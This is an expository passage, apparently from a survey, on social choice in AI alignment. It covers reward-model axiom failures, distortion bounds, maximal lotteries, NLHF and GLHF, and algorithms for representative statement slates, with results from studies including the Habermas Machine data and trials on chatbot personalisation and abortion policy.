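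They show that a fixed budget can cause the problem even with one voter. Suppose the voter's weights are (0.5, 1) and the responses are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The voter slightly prefers the last response to (0, 0). If the fitted weights must have length 1, the two comparisons with (1, 0) dominate the fit and pull the weights almost entirely onto the first feature. The reward of (−0.01, 0.01) then falls below zero, so it ranks below (0, 0). The voter's own weights, scaled down to length 1, would have ranked all three correctly, but the fit improves more from widening the large gap between (1, 0) and the other two, which was already in the right direction.

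These failures can't happen when there are enough features. If there are at most d + 1 responses, and their feature vectors aren't specially aligned, a linear reward can fit any set of scores, up to a constant. The fit then ranks the responses by Borda score, which respects unanimity. An embedding with 768 numbers would be enough for any ordinary set of responses to one prompt. But a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, and a training set contains thousands of comparisons, more than the number of weights.

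### Majorities alone are not enough

One remedy is to reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before fitting the linear reward. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency, but neither it nor any other linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority restores Pareto optimality.

The example has nine responses, each described by four features. For each feature, one response has a 1 on it and 0 on the others, and another has a −1 on it and 0 on the others. The ninth response, the compromise, has 1/5 on every feature. Each of the five voters ranks one of the four positive responses first and the compromise second. Their first choices differ enough that the compromise beats every other response by majority.

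No linear reward can rank the compromise first, so any rule that chooses one must place another response above it. The compromise's reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest of their absolute values. One of the other eight responses earns exactly that largest value.

That would be acceptable if some voter agreed. But for each of the eight responses, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five rankings in which nobody puts that response first, so everyone prefers the compromise to it. All these sets have the same majority preferences, so a rule that uses only majorities must give the same answer for all of them. For at least one set, that answer goes against every voter's preference. Avoiding this requires information about which majorities are unanimous.

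Ge and colleagues' own rule uses that information. They call it leximax Copeland subject to PO, and it fills the ranking from the top:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins, and list the pairs on which everyone agrees.
2. Take the response with the most wins. Check whether any weights rank it first while putting every unanimous pair in the right order.
3. If there are none, try the response with the next most wins, and so on until one passes. It takes first place.
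4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue down the list.

Each check tests whether any weights give every required winner a score at least 1 higher than the loser's. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For m responses, the procedure needs on the order of m² checks.

In the example with X, Y and Z, the majority's ranking is also the order of wins, and the weights (1, 4) pass every check, so the rule returns that ranking. With the nine responses, the compromise fails its check and the rule moves on to the four positive responses. The next one also fails if nobody ranks it first, because everyone then prefers the compromise to it.

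The procedure always has a ranking to choose, because each voter's own ranking is possible and puts every unanimous pair in the order everyone agrees on. This assumes that every voter's preferences are linear in the features. The rule also satisfies two other axioms: a response that most voters rank first comes first, and the winner still wins if a voter moves it up their ranking.

It still breaks separability, which requires that if a rule gives two groups the same ranking separately, it also gives that ranking when the groups are combined. Ge and colleagues also study a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which chooses the possible ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. This version satisfies separability and majority consistency but fails Pareto optimality. Forcing it to follow every unanimous preference between two options breaks separability.

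Another practical difficulty is that the Pareto axiom applies only when everyone agrees, which large groups hardly ever do. If each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of preferring one response to another, five people will all agree 77 per cent of the time, but 100 people will do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the axiom matters more in constitutional AI, where the voters can be a handful of written principles. Breaking the axiom there would mean rewarding an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

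### Larger models, better data and slack

Rewards more flexible than linear ones can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can break both axioms. Their construction takes two groups of voters who disagree about every pair of responses except one very close pair. It then adds enough other responses to force the fitted reward into a shape that misorders the close pair. The construction needs four responses for a reward of degree 1 and 112 for one of degree 10. They prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind language models.

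These are worst cases, and they need more responses as the reward becomes more flexible. They show that no fixed model is safe on all data, but not how often a large model trained on ordinary data would go wrong.

Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and suppose that the differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. The fit then satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two voters' weights point in different directions. With such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and how closely they line up with that voter's own. If all voters agree on a direction and the fit gets it wrong, tilting the fitted weights towards that direction brings them closer to every voter's, so the original fit can't have had the lowest loss.

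A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Both conditions matter, because Hollender and Kraiczy also give an example where the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, and the axiom fails.

Majority consistency fails even on this ideal data, but they doubt it is desirable there. Suppose a share p of voters have one list of weights and the rest have another. As p passes one half, the axiom requires the result to jump from the second list to the first. A developer might reasonably prefer to move gradually between them. This is the old dispute between Condorcet and Borda, and proving that a method breaks a majority axiom doesn't settle it.

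Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged and relax the reward. They let each response's reward depart from its linear score by an individual correction, called slack, and minimize the total slack needed to satisfy the axioms. They delete enough majority preferences to break any cycles, then require the corrected rewards to agree, by some margin, with the remaining ones and with every unanimous preference. Since the constraints and the objective are linear, they can solve the problem with a single linear program. Its solutions satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency and rank any Condorcet winner first. Unlike Ge and colleagues' rule, the program always has a solution, whether or not the voters' preferences are linear.

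But the corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so only the linear part can score a new response. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore have a second program that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system in which a language model drafts statements for groups to deliberate over. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers pooled 500 elections at a time, described each statement by a 768-number embedding, and counted how many preferences the linear rewards reversed.

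| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The standard fit reversed the preference of all five people on about one unanimous pair in 45, so the Pareto failure does occur outside specially built examples. The much larger figure for majorities is less surprising, because the programs are designed to match majorities and the Bradley–Terry fit isn't. The comparison also tests each method on the same preferences it was fitted to. With 768 weights and only 1,500 independent differences between statements, some of the programs' advantage could be overfitting. A test on unseen statements would be more informative.

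Research on linear social choice has expanded from single responses to a system's overall effects. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is an instance of linear social choice whenever linear functions can represent people's utilities. It sets aside preference estimation and examines which methods are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. It analyses these methods in a space of impacts instead of a list of texts. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one person chosen at random decides. Lying gains you nothing under this method, because your report matters only if you are chosen, and then you get what you asked for. The method also satisfies Pareto optimality, because no dictator would reverse a preference that everyone shares, but it doesn't take majorities into account.

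### The case that RLHF does better than the theorems suggest

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it fails so many axioms. In their answer, they assume that exactly one person labels each comparison, because companies would have to pay twice as much for two people to judge the same pair. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles.

Every share P(y ≻ z) in the data is then either 1 or 0, as with majority labels. Borda and Copeland coincide, so the fit ranks responses by how many comparisons they won. Xiao and colleagues conclude that if some response beat all the others, it gets the highest reward, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit recovers it. They call this good behaviour of RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels, and recommend the Copeland version to anyone who can afford more labels.

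The theorem is correct, but when each pair has only one label, the majority it refers to is one person's choice. Suppose that we draw a random member of our five-voter population separately for each pair of A, B and C, and that person labels the pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.36, B wins both with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. A is therefore less likely to win than B, even though most people prefer A to each of the others. On average, a response's number of recorded wins is proportional to its Borda score, so single labels add randomness to Borda's rule without turning it into a majority rule for the population.

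The assumption may not describe the data collection well either. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's account, in which labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks the whole slate, the labels can't form a cycle and the winner is that person's favourite, so for a single prompt this is random dictatorship. But a reward model also learns from many similar prompts that different people labelled. The more it treats the responses to those prompts as alike, the more the labels add up to population shares again and the fit moves back towards Borda.

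The defence also means giving up Pareto optimality. If the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, the fit gives all three the same reward, even when the recorded labels on each pair are unanimous. Xiao and colleagues reply that no method could satisfy the axiom when individual labels can be cyclic.

Their argument is about the structure of the labels. They don't claim that real populations rarely have cycles, and the mathematical results on that question are mixed. They report from earlier work, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), that with just three labellers the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) infers that reward-based alignment is statistically fragile when preferences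 can take any form.

Cycles are much less likely when the slate is short. If three voters rank three alternatives at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, and it rises to only about 9 per cent with a very large number of voters. Real people usually agree more than random rankings do, which should make cycles rarer. A cycle among inferior responses also doesn't affect the choice of a winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* notes that a Condorcet winner can exist alongside cycles, although there must be a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner. The failures in this section can also happen without cycles. There are none in the preferences of our five voters, or in those of the voters who prefer the copy of Z to Z.

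Xiao and colleagues also question whether picking the right winner is the proper test, since a language model gives different responses with different probabilities. If three people prefer A and two prefer B, they suggest that the model should answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The Bradley–Terry fit does this when there are only two responses. When there are more, they propose to divide the population into groups whose preferences a Bradley–Terry model can describe, match each group separately, and average the results by group size. In the five-voter example, this gives A 60 per cent, B 40 per cent and C 0. If we turn the ordinary fit's rewards directly into probabilities, A gets 38 per cent, B gets 51 and C gets 11, although nobody ranks C first.

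## Choosing for the highest average satisfaction

Giving A 60 per cent of the answers because 60 per cent of people like it best doesn't account for how much they like it. On the utilitarian view, the best response is the one with the highest average utility, so a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a small loss to many. Someone who was equally likely to be any of the users and wanted the best expected result would make the same choice. But developers collect comparisons, which don't record utilities.

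Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this loses. A method's distortion is the highest average utility achievable with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half the highest achievable average. The distance-based distortion described earlier is also a worst-case ratio, but it puts everyone in one space, so if you like x and y and I like x, I have to like y as well. Here, people can assign any utilities between 0 and 1.

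### What a win rate hides

Gölz and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately. Someone with utilities u picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and β describes how reliably people choose what they value more. (This β is unrelated to the one that set the strength of optimisation in RLHF.) At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time. Each person makes a few comparisons, possibly only one.

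Suppose β = 5 and 30 per cent of people gain 1 from having x instead of y, while the other 70 per cent lose 0.3. On average x is better by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first group picks x 99.3 per cent of the time and the second group 18.2 per cent of the time, so x wins only

$$0.3 \times 0.993 + 0.7 \times 0.182 \approx 0.43$$

of the comparisons. Now take a different population in which everyone values y 0.06 more than x. With so small a difference they often pick x anyway, and x again wins 43 per cent. Unlimited single comparisons of x and y would look the same in both populations, although x is the better choice for the first and y for the second.

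This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A loss of 0.3 lowers a person's chance of picking x by 32 percentage points, while a gain of 1, more than three times as large, raises it by only 49. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises whenever the curve linking utility differences to choice probabilities isn't a straight line.

Some randomness in people's choices is still better than none. In the opening section's five-voter example, the rankings couldn't determine whether A or B had the higher average utility, because that depended on whether the three voters who prefer A value B at 0.9 or at 0.1. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons in either case. At β = 5, the three voters in the first case choose B often enough that B, which has the higher average, wins 62 per cent. In the second case, A has the higher average and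 still wins 60 per cent. This randomness also lets Gölz and colleagues give bounds on distortion that depend on β but not on the number of alternatives. Without it, the distortion of even the best randomised rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of alternatives, and Borda's is infinite.

The model estimates strength of feeling from how inconsistently people answer, so it matters that β is the same for everyone. Suppose half of the annotators prefer x by 0.5 and half prefer y by 0.5, so the averages are equal. If the first half answer carefully, with β = 5, and the second half hurry, with β = 1, x wins 65 per cent of the comparisons. A method that assumes everyone has the same β would conclude that x's supporters care more, when they only answered more carefully.

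### The loss that no method can avoid

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many alternatives. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10.

The proof uses a population in which either response in any pair is equally likely to be chosen. At β = 5, suppose about 20 per cent of people value one response, a, at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value a at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks a, and the second group picks it 38 per cent of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons overall. The other responses tie with each other because each person values them equally. Response a has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, but the comparisons can't be used to tell which response is a. With a long list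 of responses, any method will almost certainly pick one of the others and achieve about two-fifths of the highest possible average utility. Reducing the value the majority places on the other responses, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties, raises the ratio of a's average utility to theirs from 2.5 to 2.53.

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a realistic value for β is about 4.6, at which people choose their least preferred response over their most preferred one 1 per cent of the time. The bound is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. A method can still lose more than half of the achievable utility, though only in a population constructed to produce such a loss. The ratio also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. If everyone in the example got another 0.5 of utility from every response, the gap between a and the others would stay the same,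 but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.2.

Lower values of β give better bounds because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences. A response's margin of victory is then roughly proportional to its lead in average utility. But a low β also makes answers nearly random, so each one carries little information and this accuracy requires many more people.

### Maximal lotteries

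One voting rule, called maximal lotteries, achieves the lower bound exactly. It is based on a game in which two players each secretly name an alternative. The first player's score is the majority margin, which is the share of people who prefer the first player's alternative minus the share who prefer the second's. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. Such a lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

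If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. When majorities form a cycle, any fixed choice loses to something, so the lottery has to mix. In the opening section's profile of 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C. The lottery's average margin, in votes, is 7r − q against A, p − 3r against B, and 3q − 7p against C. None of these can be negative, and setting all three to zero gives

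$$q = 7r, \qquad p = 3r, \qquad p + q + r = 1$$

so r = 1/11. The lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's large win over A therefore increases the probability of B, which beats C. Borda elected C in this profile, but the lottery chooses it least often. A language model already draws its answers at random, so choosing by lottery may seem less strange here than in an election.

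To prove that maximal lotteries match the lower bound, Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. For any two alternatives,

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

The 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, where it is steepest, and ℓ is its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference. At β = 5, the right side is 1.25 U(x) − 0.493 U(y). Suppose x is drawn from the maximal lottery and y is the alternative with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore, U(y) is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times the lottery's average utility.

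Borda's guarantee is weaker. It also applies to RLHF, which becomes Borda's rule when nothing limits how far the model can move, and to leaderboards that fit the same scores to people's votes. A Borda winner is sure to do well only against a randomly drawn response and may lose to the best one. The proof therefore has to compare the winner with an average response, and that response with the best one. Using the inequality twice gives a bound equal to the square of the optimal factor, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues also show that Borda's distortion is always worse than the optimum when there are at least three alternatives, and that for large β it is at least about β, roughly twice the optimum. Exactly how fast it grows, between β and β², remains unknown.

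All these figures assume unlimited comparisons. With a limited number, a maximal lottery can lose more utility to sampling error. If everyone makes one comparison and the m responses are equally common, keeping this loss below ε takes on the order of m² ln(m/ε)/ε² people for a fixed β. Ten times as many responses therefore require about a hundred times as many people. This makes the result suitable for a list of candidate responses fixed in advance, but it can't cover every text a model might write.

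### When the model has to stay near its starting point

In practice, training keeps a language model close to its reference model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds this restriction to the same game. Developers first need a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people would prefer the first. The players are now two language models, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's and penalized for moving away from the reference model. The goal is an equilibrium, where neither model can improve its result by changing alone. There are too many possible responses to list, so developers usually approach the equilibrium through self-play, in which a model trains against versions of itself.

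NLHF keeps the optimal guarantee for any reference model and any limit on how far the trained model can move from it. The proof barely changes. The best permitted model is one of the opponents in the game, so the NLHF model wins against it at least half the time. With a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares the NLHF model with the best model that is no further from the reference model than the NLHF model is.

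RLHF can do much worse. Suppose β = 5 and there are three responses:

| Response | Value to 97.5% of people | Value to 2.5% | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.00% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.14% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

Response c is by far the best and gets the highest reward. Suppose 99.5 per cent of the responses sampled for comparison are c. The rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often people choose them over c, and b does slightly better because a few people like it very much. Suppose too that the reference model produces a and b equally often and c almost never. If the limit allows the model to double the probability of a or b but not to make c common, RLHF chooses b, although a would give people 7.8 times as much utility. NLHF favours a because it compares a with b directly, and people pick a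 71 per cent of the time.

The gap grows exponentially with β. A version of this example with β = 10 has a ratio of about 640, while NLHF's guarantee is 5. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the sampling method can favour particular pairs instead of drawing the two responses independently.

These examples require comparison data that look nothing like the reference model's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the 2026 paper whose more favourable results on RLHF appear in the previous section, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer cuts off extreme scores before optimising. In a representative case, the distortion then grows roughly in proportion to βB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the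 reference model. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 7. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, the same as NLHF's up to a constant factor. A developer who samples the compared responses from the reference model therefore has much less reason to abandon RLHF than the 2025 results suggested. The case for NLHF is stronger when the data come from other models or older versions.

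Both papers' guarantees are for average utility and assume idealised training. Gölz and colleagues study one prompt at a time and assume that the model can learn the ideal mix of answers for each. They do not address how to predict preferences on prompts that nobody has judged, which is where the linear reward models of the previous section went wrong. It is an open question whether NLHF's advantage still holds when a preference model has to generalise.

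### What a second question reveals

A response can have a high average utility and still serve a minority badly. A response worth 0.8 to nine people in ten and nothing to the tenth has an average utility of 0.72, which is higher than that of a response worth 0.7 to everyone. Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient. Taking inequality into account requires knowing how utilities are spread, and single comparisons may not contain that information.

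In the linear model of Ge and colleagues, single comparisons reveal which response has the highest average utility but not the spread of utilities. Finding the highest average is possible despite the lower bound above because the model makes two assumptions. First, every person's list of weights has length 1, so everyone feels equally strongly overall. Second, the researcher can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Someone who hardly cares about one pair must then care a lot about another, and questions about other pairs will reveal this.

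The method asks each person about a randomly chosen direction and adds up the directions that people favour. By symmetry, a person's expected contribution points in the direction of their own weights and has the same length for everybody, so the sum points in the direction of the population's average weights. This expected contribution shrinks as the number of features grows, from a length of 0.32 with two features to about 0.014 with 768.

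Finding the spread requires asking each person a second question. Suppose that in one town, half the people want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody minds how formal they are. In another town, half want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody minds the length. Any single comparison splits both towns evenly. But suppose each person compares two pairs of answers, where the longer answer is slightly more formal in the first pair and slightly less formal in the second. Each person in the first town chooses the longer answer both times or neither time, while each person in the second town chooses it exactly once.

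If each person makes two comparisons, a developer can learn the whole distribution of weights. The developer could then maximise, for example, the average minus some multiple of the standard deviation, or Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both have an average of 2, but Nash welfare favours the first because multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

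One graded question can replace the two comparisons. It asks whether a person prefers one response to another by more than a fixed amount, and for almost any such amount, one answer per person is enough to identify the whole distribution. Halpern and colleagues add that asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal nearly everything about the distribution under suitable assumptions, and that the time someone takes to answer can indicate how strongly they feel.

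Without the linear model, a second comparison helps less. Suppose each person in the coin-toss population above compares a with two other responses, and their answers are independent given their utilities. Response a wins both comparisons with 31 per cent of people, while an ordinary response compared with two other ordinary ones wins both with 25 per cent. A method could therefore identify a as unusual, but it could not show whether a fifth of the people love a or hate it, because a population with the opposite preferences would produce the same pairs of answers. Ordinary voting rules don't use the link between a person's answers, and for these rules Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to any number of comparisons per person. The extension covers every rule that gives an alternative no more than an equal share of the probability if it loses to all others. Borda and maximal lotteries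 both meet this condition.

### A guarantee for every group at once

Another way to protect minorities is to give different people different answers. Chatbots with user accounts often have some information about who is asking. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use such information to extend the optimal distortion bound from the whole population to each of many groups at once. They compare what each group receives with the best single lottery for that group.

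If the groups don't overlap, running NLHF on each one separately is enough. A retired nurse with children belongs to several groups, however, and can receive only one answer at a time. Learning a separate lottery for every combination of memberships would split the data too finely, since 20 groups have more than a million possible combinations. The researchers' algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), works as follows:

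1. Keep one lottery and one weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, average the lotteries of the groups they belong to, using the current weights and learning rates.
3. Show the user two responses and record which one they prefer.
4. Adjust the lotteries of all the user's groups towards responses that did well, and raise the weight of any group whose lottery did better than the average from step 2.
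5. After the last user, average the policies from all the rounds.

If enough people take part, with high probability no permitted fixed lottery wins much more than half of its comparisons against the final policy in any group. By the straight-line inequality, this gives the same factor as before, 2.53 at β = 5. One comparison per person is enough. The number of people required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. With four responses, six groups and β = 5, the formula guarantees a sampling loss below 0.04 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population if about 2.1 million people take part.

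Brodkey and colleagues also prove a better bound for groups whose members mostly agree. Suppose a group's best lottery gives its members an average satisfaction of 0.80, and giving each member their personal favourite would raise it to 0.85. At β = 5, the general bound guarantees an average of only 0.32, but the new one guarantees about 0.72, apart from sampling error. If all the members share a favourite that the model may always choose, the distortion approaches 1. The argument also applies to ordinary NLHF when the whole population nearly agrees, so the worst-case factor describes deeply divided populations.

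They tested the algorithm on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The six overlapping groups were everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. In both cases they generated one comparison per respondent from the ratings, trained on 90 per cent of respondents and measured utility on the rest. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

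| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF treating everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing uniformly at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, serving everyone a random coffee was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned a single lottery for the whole population. Those methods raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

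The simulated respondents in the table always chose the option they had rated higher, a case in which the theory guarantees nothing. With β = 4, where the guarantee is 2.07, GLHF's worst-group figures were 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers. These are far better than the bound and took a few thousand comparisons at most. However, the studies are small, and the researchers chose the coffee groups after looking at part of the data. The guarantee also covers only groups that are named in advance and whose members the system can recognise, and it applies only to the average within each group.

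## Representing groups with several outputs

Often nobody can identify in advance which groups matter, and people who agree on one question may disagree on the next. Another way to protect minorities is to return a set of outputs instead of a single result: several statements, several reward models, or a model that varies its answers. Supporters of this approach want to show disagreement instead of resolving it. The set should be small enough to use and should represent every sizeable group.

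Polis, a consultation platform that has informed national policy in Taiwan, already produces sets of this kind. Participants submit short comments and vote on each other's, and a report then highlights a few of them. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out that choosing these comments is equivalent to electing a committee by approval votes. They also point out that Polis's main method amounts to picking the comments with the most approvals, which can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 60 of 100 people approve one set of five comments and the other 40 approve a different five, a report that highlights five comments will include only those approved by the 60.

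### What a group of 20 can claim

Justified representation entitles the 40 to some representation. With 100 people and five places on the slate, each place corresponds to 20 people. If 20 or more people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the slate. In general, with n people and a slate of k statements, the group needs at least n/k members. Nobody has to list the groups beforehand, because the condition covers every set of 20 or more people who approve the same statement.

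The requirement is weak. It allows a slate with one statement for the 60 and four for the 40. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) notes that it can hold even when hardly anyone likes the slate. Suppose 100 people form five camps of 20, and each camp has a statement that only its members approve. The slate instead contains five statements that are each approved by only one person, with one such person in every camp. The only groups of 20 that agree on anything are whole camps, and each camp has a member who approves a statement on the slate, so the slate meets the requirement even though 95 people approve nothing on it.

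Maximising coverage, the number of people who approve at least one statement, would avoid this. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes coverage as an alternative to proportional representation, and says that almost all the work on representative slates has been academic. But coverage ignores the size of groups. If 96 people all approve one statement and four others each approve only their own, the five-statement slate with the best coverage gives four places to those four people.

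In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues account for group size with a stricter condition, balanced justified representation. People now rate statements on a scale, and each person is assigned one statement from the slate, with 20 people per statement. The slate fails if, for some rating level, 20 or more people would all rate the same other statement at or above that level and their own assigned statements below it. A slate with one statement for the 60 and four for the 40 now fails, because only 20 of the 60 can be assigned the statement they like, and the other 40 are all assigned statements they rate lower.

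The complaint has to refer to a common level because a stronger condition can be impossible to meet. Suppose that 20 people could object whenever they all preferred some other statement to their own. Now scale this down to six people and three chosen statements, so that two people are enough for a complaint. Three of the people rank A, B and C in the Condorcet cycle from the opening section, and the other three rank D, E and F in the same way. Each trio dislikes the other's statements. With only three statements chosen, at least one trio gets no more than one from its cycle. If that statement is A, two of the trio's members prefer C and can object. The same happens with any other choice.

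Fish and colleagues also judge each person's representation by one statement instead of adding up that person's ratings across the slate. For example, a slate might have two places and represent two people. Each person has a statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two compromises that both people rate 2. Adding up ratings favours the compromises, which give each person a total of 4 instead of 3, but the balanced condition requires the two personal statements. Fish and colleagues prefer this because readers learn little about what people think from vague, inoffensive statements.

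The balanced condition allows the slate of five eccentric statements, since one satisfied member per camp is still enough. But Fish and colleagues' algorithm would not choose that slate, because it searches for statements that 20 people rate highly.

### Finding the statements

The condition has to hold against every statement anyone could write, not just those on a list. The algorithm relies on two operations, which Fish and colleagues assign to a language model. A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns the rating the person would give it. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. As r increases, the statement has to appeal to more people, from one person at r = 1 to everyone when r equals the size of the group.

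For 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Use the generative query with r = 20 to get a statement for everyone still waiting.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 people who rate it highest, and match them to it.
3. Remove those 20 people and repeat until the slate has five statements.

This works for any group of at least 20 people who would all rate some statement x at 5 or more. At the start of the first round in which the algorithm removes one of them, the whole group is still waiting, so x is available with a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The generative query must therefore return a statement whose 20th-highest rating is also at least 5. All 20 people removed in that round, including the group's member, rate their statement at 5 or more, so the group has no complaint. The argument holds even if nobody has written or thought of x, so it covers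 an unlimited set of texts.

It does assume that the model can read everyone's views at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how preferences are structured, no algorithm can succeed if each generative query covers at most 16 of the 100 people. If every set of 16 people has a statement that only they like, the query may return such a statement each time and miss one that everybody likes. Five such statements satisfy at most 80 people, and the other 20 have a valid complaint. Queries that cover 20 people would be enough in principle, but the model might have to try an enormous number of groups. Random samples solve the problem when opinions have enough structure.

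### Two trials

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues used the method to study people's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, with funding from an OpenAI programme on democratic input. They recruited 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender and race. Participants considered three scenarios, answered four questions in their own words and rated six example statements. GPT-4 then used these answers to predict how they would rate new statements.

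The generative query was harder to build. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to write bland statements when it read everyone's views together. They had it write several candidate statements for different sets of participants, including groups with similar opinions, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

Each of the five final statements consisted of a rule, a reason for it and an example. None opposed personalisation altogether. Four combined privacy and data security with users' control over what the chatbot stores, and the fifth said that chatbots should never give inaccurate or misleading information.

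A new sample of 100 people rated all five statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the total rating was as high as possible. Seventy-five people said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", 6 "somewhat" and 1 "not at all". Nobody rated another statement higher than the one they were assigned.

These figures are hard to interpret because each person had five chances to find a statement that captured their view perfectly. If each statement had a 24 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, 75 per cent of people would find at least one that did. The trial also had no competing slate, so it could not show whether the algorithm had helped.

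An August 2024 trial on abortion policy did include a comparison slate. Fish and colleagues again used 100 people to produce their slate and 100 others to judge it, this time on a scale from 0 to 6. They produced the comparison slate by giving GPT-4o all the answers in a single prompt and asking for five statements. They also looked for the largest group that could justify a complaint about one slate by pointing to a statement on the other.

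| Measure | Algorithm's slate | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The algorithm's slate did better on every measure, but the single prompt's slate came close. Each method produced only one slate, so another run might change the order. For each slate, the largest group was well below the 20 people needed for a valid complaint. However, this test considered only the five statements on the rival slate, while the theorem covers every possible text.

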